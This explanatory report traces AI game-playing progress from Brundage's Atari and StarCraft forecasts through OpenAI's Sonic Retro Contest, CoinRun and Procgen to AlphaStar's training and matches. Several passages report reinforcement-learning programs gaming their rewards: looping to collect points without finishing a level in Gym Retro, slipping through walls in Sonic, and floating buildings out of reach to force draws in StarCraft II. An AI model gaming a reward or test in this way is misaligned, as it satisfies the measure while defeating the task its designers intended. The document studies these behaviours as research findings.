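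### Brundage extends the Atari trend

Grace and colleagues acknowledged that experts do not predict well in every field, citing a long-running study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They hoped AI would be different because progress on some measures, including game playing, had been fairly regular.

In April 2016 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, plotted the best mean and median human-normalised scores (0% for random play, 100% for a professional tester) that any single method had achieved over several dozen Atari games. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to each set of scores and extended them into the future. In May he predicted that the best median score would be roughly 190% to 250% by the end of the year.

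He judged that forecast about right, since two DeepMind papers had reported results near the bottom and top of his range. But he later put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% for a program whose settings researchers had tuned separately for each game. The forecast therefore seems right only if the tuned program counts.

In January 2017 Brundage published a longer list of forecasts, each with a probability. A year later Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, went through the results. These are the game forecasts he could judge by then, with the squared error that each adds to his Brier score:

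| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Score above 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| A program matches the 2016 method A3C on Atari with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
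| Mean and median above 120% on Labyrinth, DeepMind's set of 3D tasks | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No human beats the Go program AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| One of the top three bots in the annual StarCraft contest uses deep learning | 60% | False | 0.36 |

Brundage got the Atari ranges by extending his graph again. The 300–500% range covered both linear progress and a moderate exponential, and the narrower range assumed the exponential. Late in the year, a system called Ape-X reached a median of 434%, which made both forecasts correct. The two are nearly one forecast, because any score between 400% and 500% makes both true.

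Brundage had no trend to extend for Montezuma's Revenge, the platform game on which the deep Q-network had made almost no progress. Programs were already scoring near 75% of the tester's level, and he relied on a few experts who were optimistic about faster progress. One run of a 2016 program had passed 120%, but researchers could not reliably reproduce the result with different random starting conditions. Brundage counted the forecast as false because researchers normally report an average over several runs. The best median score passed 400% while this game remained unsolved, so the median trend implied little about the all-Atari milestone.

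Brundage's StarCraft forecast narrowly failed. The fourth-placed bot in the contest used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), but none of the top three did. The forecast's heading was "StarCraft progress via deep learning", and researchers had made progress on smaller parts of the game, so a generous judge could have called it true. Brundage instead applied the stricter test he had written under the heading.

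The forecast about learning from less data was hard to judge because papers often leave out how much practice a program had. Brundage thought a program called Rainbow had passed A3C's score after about 10 million frames, a figure he read off a graph. Marc Bellemare, first author of the paper that introduced the Arcade Learning Environment, at first thought Rainbow had narrowly missed the 5% target, because he assumed A3C had used about 320 million frames. After comparing several papers, he decided the figure was probably closer to a billion and changed his answer.

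### What the Brier score leaves out

Brundage calculated a Brier score of 0.22 for the whole list, which also covered subjects such as speech recognition. Answering 50% throughout would have scored 0.25, and he called his result better than chance, "but barely". He said he would leave out a secondary forecast about transfer learning (using skills from one task on another), but his published formula mistakenly includes it as a failure. Without it, the other eleven forecasts give 0.21.

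All his errors came from expecting too much progress. He noted that this was partly because of how he had worded the forecasts, since fast progress could not make a forecast of "above 120%" wrong. He also found that his extrapolations had done better than forecasts based on a few experts' opinions or on how fashionable a research area seemed. That fits the political study that Grace and colleagues cited, although a handful of overlapping forecasts from one year can't establish the pattern.

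Bellemare helped judge the Atari forecasts and agreed they were true as written, but he objected to treating the scores as a measure of better methods. Ape-X runs many copies of the game at once, and each copy sends its most useful experiences to a central program that learns from them. This takes far more computing power and practice than the programs of 2016 used. He wrote that comparing such systems with earlier ones is "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers".

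Among systems using computing resources comparable to those of 2016, Rainbow had the best median score that Brundage knew of, 223%, well short of 300%. The high mean scores also came from somewhat longer training, about 300 million frames instead of the usual 100 or 200 million. Bellemare thought that all three score forecasts would have failed if everyone had been limited to 2016 levels of computing. Counting them as false raises Brundage's score on the eleven forecasts from 0.21 to 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

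Bellemare also saw a case for the other side, because getting a learning method to work across a large number of machines is an achievement in itself. The right comparison depends on the purpose of the forecast. Someone who wants to know when a program will reach a certain score should include gains from computing power, since laboratories will use whatever they can afford. The 2016 survey did this openly, since its questions were about what the best-resourced laboratories could do. But anyone using the trend to judge how quickly learning methods are improving has to separate better methods from greater computing power, or they will mistake a laboratory's larger budget for a scientific advance.

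### The StarCraft bet

Brundage also gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. This was a much easier target than the survey's StarCraft milestone, since any professional would do and the program did not have to play from video. He said he did not know the best way to measure success because such a match could take many forms. By January 2018 the forecast had become a bet, and in his review he marked it as too soon to judge.

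DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional player on 12 December 2018, with less than three weeks left. According to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, it won all five games, though its opponent was not playing his usual race (one of the game's three armies). AlphaStar won another series on 19 December. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when Fortune (2019) and other outlets reported them.

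There appears to be no public record of how the bet was settled. Brundage's forecast was about when a program would beat a professional, not when the public would hear of it, so the December wins seem to make it true. A judge who closed the question on New Year's Eve, before the wins were public, would have called it false. The result would have decided who had to pay, but it makes no difference to Brundage's accuracy, since a 50% forecast scores the same either way.

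## The OpenAI Retro Contest of 2018

Brundage forecast scores on Atari games that the programs had already practised for weeks of game time. On 5 April 2018, OpenAI opened a two-month contest that tested programs on levels they had never seen. *Retro Contest* (2018) objects that training and testing on the same game favours algorithms that are good at memorising.

In a game whose levels never change, a program can learn to press "jump" at a certain moment without learning that there is an enemy to jump over. It will do well until someone moves the enemy. Its score on the original level doesn't show whether it recognises enemies or has memorised a list of button presses.

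### Gym Retro

OpenAI ran the contest on Gym Retro, software that lets a learning program play old console games through an emulator. For each game, Gym Retro needs the game's code, a saved starting position, a file showing where the console's memory stores values such as the score, and a definition of the reward. The learning program always receives a screen image and a reward and sends back button presses, so researchers can switch games without rewriting the program. OpenAI's earlier collection, Universe (2016), ran only in real time and was often unreliable because it worked out the state of the game from the screen.

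The first release added 30 games for the Sega Genesis, a console with more than 500 times as much memory as the Atari 2600. Genesis games tend to have many levels with the same physics and similar objects but different layouts, which makes them suitable for testing whether skills carry over between levels.

OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) announced the full version of the platform on 25 May, with over 1,000 games. OpenAI wanted to study whether a program could carry skills from one game to another, and it regarded the Sonic contest as an easier problem. Existing algorithms did very well at games like the spaceship shooter Gradius, which gives points for every hit and mostly requires fast reactions. They struggled when rewards were rare or the player had to plan more than a few seconds ahead. In some games, the program found a loop where it could keep collecting points, and it never finished the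 level.

### How the Sonic test worked

Nichol and colleagues took their 58 levels from three Sonic games. Each game has several zones with their own scenery and objects, and most zones have two or three acts with different layouts. To choose the 11 test levels, the researchers picked zones at random and took one act from each, leaving 47 levels for training. Green Hill Zone Act 2 was a test level, while Acts 1 and 3 were training levels. A program trained on those two acts would have encountered most of the objects in Act 2, but not its layout.

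Programs could train on the 47 levels for as long as their designers liked, but they had only a million timesteps on each test level. That allows at least 222 attempts, since an attempt lasts at most five minutes. Nichol and colleagues considered this limit the most important part of the procedure, because a program with unlimited time might learn each test level from scratch and not need its earlier training.

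An attempt ends when the player reaches the end of the level, loses a life or runs out of time. The 1,000-point time bonus falls steadily to zero over the five-minute limit, so a player who finishes in one minute scores 9,000 + 800 = 9,800. A player who dies halfway through the level scores 4,500.

Players usually score by going right, but some levels require them to turn back. In Labyrinth Zone Act 2, an average player spends 20 to 30 seconds going left and then regaining the lost distance. If the reward follows Sonic's position, a program loses points for going left even when the level requires it. Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded their own programs during training only for getting further right than before in the same attempt. The programs then lost no points for turning back, but the reward still didn't indicate when to do so.

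The organisers also tried to prevent memorised solutions. Each action lasts four frames and has a one-in-four chance of starting a frame late, so the same sequence of button presses does not always produce the same result. OpenAI still found that one program had learned to slip through the walls of a level to get further right.

### People against the standard algorithms

Four people set the human baseline. They practised on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for one hour, and averaged 7,438 points. Nichol and colleagues compared their scores with those of several programs, including Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method. The "joint" versions had trained on the 47 training levels before being tested.

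| Player | Average score on the 11 test levels | Share of human score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,489 | 20% |
| JERK | 1,904 | 26% |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 37% |
| Joint Rainbow | 2,969 | 40% |
| Joint PPO | 3,128 | 42% |
| Humans | 7,438 | 100% |

The human players had one hour on each test level and the programs had eighteen hours, but as with Frostbite, the humans already had years of experience.

JERK ("Just Enough Retained Knowledge") is a simple script that plays without using the screen image. It runs right for 100 timesteps, jumping at random. If it has made no progress, it goes left for 70 timesteps and tries again. At the end of each attempt, it saves the button presses that took it furthest. It replays its best sequence a quarter of the time at first, rising to every time after three quarters of the million timesteps.

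This blind script scored higher than PPO did without joint training. It also scored highest of any program on three of the 11 test levels, including Hydrocity Zone Act 1, where it scored 2,613 to joint PPO's 1,250. Nichol and colleagues attributed its advantage over PPO to its perfect memory and an exploration strategy that suited Sonic. So a program could get a respectable score by memorising button presses during the test itself, even on unseen levels with random delays.

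### Joint training and fine-tuning

In joint training, one network learns to play all the training levels at once. Nichol and colleagues ran 188 copies of the game in parallel, four for each level. The training procedure calculated an adjustment to the network's weights from the latest gameplay in each copy, then applied the average. This kept the network from specialising in a few levels. The scores took hundreds of millions of timesteps to level off.

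The researchers then continued training from the trained weights on each test level for the permitted million timesteps, a step known as fine-tuning. They did this separately for each level, so nothing the program learned on one test level could help it on another.

Joint training more than doubled PPO's score, from 1,489 to 3,128. A network that starts with random weights has to spend part of its million timesteps learning what a platform looks like and that running and jumping are useful. The jointly trained network has probably learned much of this already. On Green Hill Zone Act 2, after training on the acts before and after it, joint PPO averaged 8,769, compared with 8,166 for humans and 2,478 for ordinary PPO.

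Familiar scenery did not always help. Joint PPO had trained on the other two acts of Star Light Zone, but it scored only 1,445 on the test act, while PPO without any joint training scored 2,134.

Nichol and colleagues also tested the network at different stages of joint training. Its scores on test levels hardly improved after the first few million timesteps without fine-tuning, but with fine-tuning they kept improving until about 50 million. After that, further gains on the training levels no longer raised the test scores. This suggests that the later training mostly gave the network a better starting point for learning a new level, rather than making it better at playing one immediately.

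The doubling also makes transfer look more powerful than it was. PPO learned slowly from scratch, so it had the most to gain. Rainbow's score rose by only 8% with joint training, which is within the variation between runs. By the end of the million timesteps, both versions of Rainbow scored about 3,700. The best program with joint training scored 14% more than the best one without it.

### The winners

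According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest Results*, 923 teams registered and 229 submitted programs. During the contest, a leaderboard showed how each program did on five test levels that OpenAI had made with a level editor. Teams could also watch videos of their programs playing, and they submitted about 20 versions each, so they might end up tuning their programs to those five levels. OpenAI therefore ran the final test on 11 new levels by skilled designers, running the top ten entries three times each, and the ranking changed only a little.

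| Entry | Final score | Trained on other levels first? |
|---|---|---|
| Dharmaraja | 4,692 | Yes |
| mistake | 4,446 | No |
| aborg | 4,430 | Yes |
| OpenAI's joint PPO | 4,070 | Yes |
| OpenAI's joint Rainbow | 3,843 | Yes |
| OpenAI's Rainbow | 3,498 | No |

Dharmaraja, a team of six from Alibaba and Nanjing University, improved joint PPO. They gave the network colour images instead of grey ones, allowed more button combinations, and added a reward for reaching screens that looked new. The program measured newness by reducing each screen to a short code that stays nearly the same for similar images. The team also tried some ideas specific to Sonic, but these didn't help.

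Alexandre Borghi, who competed alone as aborg, also started from joint PPO. He added training levels from Sonic games on two other consoles and changed the network's design. Performance sometimes got worse during the first 150,000 timesteps of fine-tuning, so he adjusted the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) to fix this. Colour images, which Dharmaraja used, did not work for him.

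The team called mistake, two graduate students in Beijing, trained Rainbow from scratch on each test level. They added a layer to the network and changed how many steps of actual reward were counted before adding the network's estimate of future reward. They also tried joint training, but it lowered their score. Their program began each level far behind Dharmaraja's but finished within about 5% of it overall.

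OpenAI concluded that the Sonic benchmark was good because the winners had used general methods rather than tricks that only worked in the contest. That is a fair reading of the entries, but the second-place program transferred nothing from the training levels. A high score is therefore good evidence that a program learns a new level quickly, but much weaker evidence that it has learned something general about Sonic.

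Dharmaraja's 4,692 is 63% of the human average of 7,438. The comparison is rough, because the people played the 11 test levels in Nichol and colleagues' benchmark and the winners played the 11 new ones. Joint PPO played both sets, which allows a correction. Dharmaraja beat it by 15% in the contest, and a program that beat it by 15% on the original levels would score about 3,600, or 48% of the human average. But OpenAI describes 4,692 as the top performance "after training", which may mean the score at the end of the million timesteps instead of the average over all of them. If so, the same correction gives 61%. Either way, the best program scored far below people who had played each level for an hour.

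### A yardstick without a forecast

There appears to be no public, dated forecast of how well programs would do in the contest or on Gym Retro. Metaculus' *When will AI arrive?* (2017) listed questions about poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft II and soccer, but Gym Retro did not yet exist. Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* introduced a database of 76 questions about AI progress in 2019, after the contest had ended. The organisers gave the contest a maximum score and a human baseline, but no predicted date for reaching either.

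The most closely related forecast is the survey's pooled median of late 2028 for the random-game task from AI Impacts. The contest was easier than that task in two ways, since the test levels came from a familiar game and programs could play each level for over a hundred times as long. The contest's results gave little reason to think the forecast was too pessimistic.

### How many levels a program needs

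The contest had only 47 training levels, so it was hard to tell whether programs generalised badly because their methods were poor or because they had seen too little variety. Later in 2018, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, introduced CoinRun, a much simpler platform game that can generate as many levels as researchers want. The player starts on the left, and the only reward is for reaching a coin on the right without touching an obstacle.

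The researchers trained programs on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, each for 256 million timesteps. They then tested the programs on new levels with no further learning, a stricter test than the Sonic contest. They used both the three-layer network from the deep Q-network and a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels each program completed.

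| Training levels | Three-layer network: training / new levels | IMPALA network: training / new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 / 67 | 99 / 67 |
| 500 | 98 / 71 | 99 / 80 |
| 4,000 | 90 / 78 | 98 / 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 / 88 | 98 / 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 / 90 | 98 / 98 |

With 100 training levels, both programs were almost perfect on the levels they had trained on and failed a third of the new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to close most of the gap, and the three-layer network needed around 16,000. Sonic is a more complicated game, and its 47 training levels, fewer than half as many as in the smallest set here, were probably far too few for reliable generalisation.

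Cobbe and colleagues also improved the results of training on 500 levels by penalising large weights, or by covering random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles during training. Making the program act more randomly helped most. But the number of levels needed depends heavily on the game. In a maze game where the player sees only her immediate surroundings, a program trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones.

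OpenAI's next benchmark, Procgen, extended this approach to 16 games with generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that programs had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they scored as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In many of the games, a larger training set eventually raised scores on the training levels too. This is unusual in machine learning, because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. The program probably learns skills on the easier levels that it then uses on the harder ones.

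One Procgen experiment tested the complaint behind the Retro Contest. The researchers trained programs on levels in a fixed order, starting again from the first level after every failure, which roughly imitates how programs train on Atari. In most of the games, the programs became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the programs had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels. The experiment shows that a program's scores can rise steadily while it gains almost no general skill, though it doesn't prove that any particular Atari program had only memorised its game.

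Researchers then held back entire games as well as levels. The 2020 Procgen competition evaluated entries on four unpublished games and the 16 public ones, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Standard methods still struggle with new levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that PPO does significantly worse on them in all 16 games. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) offers a new set of tests for changes in how a game looks. Language-model agents are now evaluated on hidden tests too, in contests such as the 2025 Orak challenge, which included Super Mario (AIcrowd, *Final Results & Winner Announcement*).

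### Gym Retro after the contest

OpenAI said in June 2018 that it would hold another contest in a few months, but it does not seem to have done so. It released the last version of Gym Retro, *gym-retro 0.8.0*, on 1 May 2020, and the code repository has been read-only since 29 May 2026. Volunteers maintain a separate version, *stable-retro*, which accepts new games and bug fixes. They have added consoles such as the Sega Saturn and games in which two programs can fight each other.

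Dharmaraja's 4,692 appears to be the best published score under the contest's rules. Later programs might well beat it, but researchers have had little reason to test them, because there was no second contest and most of this research has moved to generated levels.

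## StarCraft II from 2017 to 2026

DeepMind and Blizzard released their StarCraft II software for AI researchers in August 2017, nine months after announcing it. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) described the software and their first attempts to train programs with it. None of those programs won a full game against the easiest of the ten built-in opponents.

The software's main interface gave programs the feature layers that Vinyals had described in 2016, which show terrain, unit health and so on separately, instead of the ordinary screen. A "raw" interface gave the program a list of all visible units with their types, positions and health. A program using it never has to move the camera, and it can command any unit directly instead of clicking on it. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that this counts as "cheating" in a comparison with people. They planned to add the colour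 image later, and *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents for playing StarCraft II* (2021) shows a rendered view of the game beside the feature layers.

The researchers tried three network designs, one of them adapted from the deep Q-network. They trained each design 100 times with different settings, for 600 million steps a run. In some runs the only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A game takes thousands of actions, and a program that starts by acting at random almost never wins, so it has few if any wins to learn from. One of the game's three races can lift its buildings off the ground, and the most successful of these programs learned to float them out of reach until the 30-minute limit made the game a draw. In other runs the reward was the game's running score, which rises as workers gather resources. Most of those programs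 left their starting workers to gather and built nothing.

Seven mini-games, each covering a small part of StarCraft, showed more clearly what the programs lacked. The table gives average scores on five of them. The tester was a novice at StarCraft, and the expert was in Grandmaster, the highest of the game's seven leagues.

| Mini-game | Best learning program | DeepMind's tester | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
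| Move to a beacon | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect mineral shards | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Fight a group of roaches | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build marines | 6 | 138 | 133 |

The programs could move units and fight a little. They failed almost completely at building marines, which first requires training workers and putting up supply depots and then barracks. The full game is largely preparation like this.

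A team could get around the problem by building more knowledge of the game into its program. *TStarBots* (2018) describes a program that chose among broad actions and left the details to hand-written controllers. It consistently beat every built-in opponent, including the three that cheat with extra resources or a view of hidden areas. In an informal test, it also beat some players in Platinum and Diamond, the fourth and fifth of the seven leagues.

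### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind wanted its program AlphaStar to reach professional level without hand-written tactics. AlphaStar first imitated human players, then improved by playing against other versions of itself. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature*, describes the final version.

At each step, AlphaStar's network receives an overview map and a list of visible units. It then chooses an action in parts: what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next step. Each choice can depend on the ones before it, so the network might choose to build a barracks, then pick a worker, then a spot near its base. There are about 10²⁶ possible combinations at each step, compared with 18 actions on an Atari joystick. The network also has a memory, so what a scout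 saw early on can influence a decision minutes later.

The researchers first trained AlphaStar to predict what people did in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22% of the game's online rankings. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. With this imitation training alone, AlphaStar ranked above 84% of human players.

The researchers also gave the network a short summary of the strategy in each recorded game. It listed the player's first 20 units and buildings in order, and everything else he had at some point in the game. The summary let one network learn many ways of playing. Without it, a network trained on one player who attacks early and another who builds up his economy might learn an average of the two.

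Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rewards were not discounted, so a win after an hour counted as much as a quick one. At this stage, the program can abandon good strategies before it learns to play them well. For example, a program skilled with ground units will handle flying units badly when it first tries them and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units, even if flying units would be better with practice.

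Vinyals and colleagues used the human games to prevent this. They penalised AlphaStar whenever its choices moved too far from those of the imitation-trained network. In some games they also gave it extra reward for following a build order sampled from a human game. During training, they judged each action partly by an estimate of who was winning, which used information about the opponent's units as well as AlphaStar's own. AlphaStar did not have this information when choosing actions.

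### Why AlphaStar needed a league

A program that practises only against its latest self can keep learning to beat that opponent without becoming a better player overall. DeepMind's October 2019 article *AlphaStar* compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. If the program currently favours rock, it learns to play paper, then scissors, and eventually rock again.

StarCraft has many cycles in which player A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million of them among the players from one training run, in games where both sides played Protoss, one of the three races.

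One remedy is to practise against all past versions equally, but this wastes games on opponents that the program already beats. AlphaStar mostly faced past opponents that gave it trouble. If w is the share of games that it wins against an opponent, its chance of facing that opponent next is proportional to:

(1 − w)^p

A larger p concentrates practice on the hardest opponents. For example, if p = 2 and AlphaStar beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time (invented numbers), the formula gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. AlphaStar then plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games.

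Even this only teaches the program to handle strategies that some opponent already uses. The league therefore included "exploiters", programs whose job was to find weaknesses. There were three kinds of player in training:

- Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past players.
- Three main exploiters looked for ways to beat the current main agents, even if the same trick would fail against anyone else.
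- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the whole league could beat.

The system periodically saved a frozen copy of each program as a new opponent. It then reset the main exploiters to the imitation-trained network so they would look for a different weakness. League exploiters had a one-in-four chance of the same reset. DeepMind's article compares exploiters to a friend who helps you practise by attacking your weak points. The league ran for 44 days, with 32 of Google's AI chips for each of the 12 programs, and produced almost 900 frozen copies.

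Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this system in smaller experiments on one map, with both sides playing Protoss. The table gives ratings on a scale where a bot that never acts scores zero. From the third row down, each version adds something to the one above it.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning added after imitation | 1,020 |
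| Penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| Strategy summaries from human games | 1,540 |
| Main exploiters | 1,693 |
| League exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, the program was still weaker than the built-in "very easy" scripted bot, which scores 418 on the same scale. Exploiters added almost 300 points. Another experiment shows that an overall rating can mislead. Plain self-play scored 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and past opponents, but its win rate against the past version it beat least often averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

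### What people supplied

AlphaStar began with a great deal of human knowledge about StarCraft, even though it contained no rule for building a barracks before marines or retreating when outnumbered.

| | Supplied by people | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | A list of units and their properties | Which units matter at each moment |
| Acting | The types of command available | Which command to give, where and when |
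| Strategy | Recorded games and summaries of build orders | How to carry out strategies and counter them |
| Judging success | Rewards for winning and for following human openings | An estimate of who is winning |

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that they needed knowledge of the game to choose what to put in the strategy summaries. They argued that their methods would apply to other problems, but imitation works only where many recordings of skilled people exist.

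AlphaStar had no hard-coded tactics, but its inputs and part of its training were specific to StarCraft. A strict judge would probably say that it broke the Atari milestones' rule against game-specific knowledge. The survey's StarCraft milestone had no such rule, so this affects what readers can infer from the result about general learning, but not whether AlphaStar met the milestone.

### The games against TLO and MaNa

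AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018, using an earlier version of this method. DeepMind's January announcement, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), says this league trained for 14 days and each program experienced up to 200 years of play. The programs could play only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. They used the raw interface, so they saw every visible unit at once without moving a camera. Fog still hid the parts of the map their own units could not see.

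Dario "TLO" Wünsch lost 5–0 playing as Protoss instead of Zerg, his usual race, although DeepMind rated his Protoss play at Grandmaster level. DeepMind then trained the programs for another week, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who specialises in Protoss, also lost 5–0. DeepMind described him as one of the ten strongest Protoss players. Korzekwa found that Komincz seemed to have finished 13th in the 2018 championship standings across all races, and cautioned that the match result did not show that AlphaStar was the stronger player in general.

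In January 2019, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar in a live game. This version could see full details only within a camera view and had to use actions to move the camera. DeepMind had trained it for seven days, and its internal rating was almost as high as that of a similar program using the raw interface. MaNa won by exploiting what Korzekwa, writing for AI Impacts, called AlphaStar's "blatant failure" to manage its units sensibly.

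The loss could mean that the camera made the game much harder, that the program needed more practice, or that AlphaStar had always had weaknesses which MaNa needed several games to find. Korzekwa leaned towards the first two explanations. The new version seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for only as long as the programs that beat TLO, which lost 94% of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa.

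He couldn't rule out the third explanation, because the league's programs learn to defend only against tactics that other programs in the league use. A single game isn't enough to decide between the explanations, but it does show that a 5–0 win is weak evidence of how a program will do once a professional has had time to study it.

### The dispute over speed

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had beaten the two professionals through better decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute in those games, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react.

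Critics replied that average action rates don't show how fast a player can make effective actions in short bursts, which matters most. Players press many keys that achieve little, and TLO's rapid-fire hotkeys inflated his average even more. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification explaining this and acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

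Korzekwa looked at what each side was doing during its fastest five-second bursts. In the second game, MaNa reached 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar 495. But MaNa's burst came early, when he was switching his selection between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's came during a battle, as it moved units individually, concentrated fire on weak enemies and used special abilities at precise moments.

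Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, partly because holding down one key can repeat an order many times. During combat they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and he found no clear case above about 450. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar exceeded 400 during combat 14 times and 500 six times. All of those actions were accurate, with no wasted key presses.

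These figures have some weaknesses. Korzekwa decided for himself which moments counted as combat, he was not an expert player, and his software sometimes placed events a few seconds too early or late. To see how easily players can inflate the count, he played one game while pressing unnecessary keys. His average rose from 50 actions per minute to 130 without much change in how well he played.

He concluded that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. His evidence makes DeepMind's comparison of averages unconvincing, but it does not show how well AlphaStar would have done if it had acted more slowly. The next version tested that better.

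### The 2019 ladder results

From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the European ladder against people who had agreed that they might face it. This final version used a camera, had a stricter speed limit and could play all three races.

AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The game's own counter can count one of these actions as up to three, so the limit is about 790 actions per minute by that measure. AlphaStar averaged far fewer, between 183 and 211 effective actions per minute depending on its race. Its highest rate, 823, was slightly above the rough maximum, and Vinyals and colleagues warned that converting between the two ways of counting is not simple. Human players had similar averages but much higher peaks.

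AlphaStar's play still differed from human play in some ways. It could select any group of its units wherever they were, and it received the type and position of enemy units that were visible on the map but outside its camera view. But it was less accurate than people at choosing a target within the view. TLO judged that its control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. DeepMind described the conditions as approved by a professional, but TLO had helped to design them and was an author of the Nature paper.

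Vinyals and colleagues reported these results from the last 90 games:

| Race | Games won | Rating | Share of players ranked below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level and, on average, placed AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 ranked players. Roughly 60 players therefore ranked above the Protoss version, 130 above the Terran version and 220 above the Zerg version.

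The rating formula gives an idea of how AlphaStar would do against them:

chance of winning = Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a rating gap into a win probability. Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance. The Protoss version would win about 46% of games against an opponent with TLO's rating of 6,336, and about 19% against one rated 500 points above its own rating.

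Korzekwa had reached a similar view from recordings that players shared before the results came out. He thought AlphaStar was beating most Grandmasters but would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO. AlphaStar sometimes trapped its own units behind buildings, crowded them into dangerous bottlenecks, or kept repeating a tactic that wasn't working. MaNa said in October that he could still spot weaknesses.

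These weaknesses may have been more serious than AlphaStar's ladder results showed, because opponents did not know they were playing it and had little chance to learn its habits. Vinyals and colleagues noted that their test did not measure how easily a player could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

The speed limit may not have been the main reason for the lower level of play. In the smaller experiments, halving the limit reduced AlphaStar's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, and removing it reduced the rating to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that without a limit, the program spent its training on fine control of units instead of learning varied strategies. But the opponents in these experiments were other programs, and superhuman control could help more against people, who can't match it.

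### Did AlphaStar meet the milestone?

The 2016 survey asked when a program could beat the best human players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". No version of AlphaStar met this description.

AlphaStar most clearly failed the video requirement. The Nature paper describes its input as a list of units and an overview map. DeepMind's accounts also refer to frames and a camera, but the camera only determined how much detail the list contained. AlphaStar did not have to recognise a unit from its appearance, notice a half-hidden one, or read the health of several units crowded together. It also received some facts that a person has to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy.

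The December 2018 wins came closest to meeting the other requirements. AlphaStar won all ten games, but TLO was playing an unfamiliar race and MaNa was not among the very best players in the world. The final version played under stronger restrictions and ranked below dozens of people on one regional ladder.

Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities counted the milestone as met when he reviewed the survey's forecasts in February 2023. A reader objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions, and said he had seen no progress since 2019. Levermore agreed that "the best human players" could mean professionals in general or the very best of them. He decided that the stricter reading was probably right and changed his verdict to false.

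Levermore also said that AlphaStar won only two-thirds of its games against Serral, whom Korzekwa had described as the current top player, even though Serral was playing under heavy restrictions. A two-thirds win rate would be enough for the milestone if the games were fair, but the restrictions make the result hard to use. The Nature paper does not report these games. Levermore also credited AlphaStar with a top-20 score, which is higher than the paper's percentages imply.

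Another participant thought the verdict could go either way. The survey asked only about feasibility and set no speed limit. He saw no reason why an unrestricted AlphaStar couldn't beat the best players, or why researchers couldn't train an image recognition program to produce AlphaStar's list of units from the screen.

The second part of this argument is fairly strong. A StarCraft recording stores commands that the game can replay, so researchers could generate huge numbers of screen images, each with a correct list of its units. Korzekwa also had the impression, from people who knew more about machine learning, that playing from the screen was within reach. But the program would have to read the image quickly and reliably throughout a game, and generating images for thousands of simultaneous practice games would make training more expensive. The first part is more doubtful, because nobody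 has shown that removing the speed limit would be enough for a program to beat the best players regularly.

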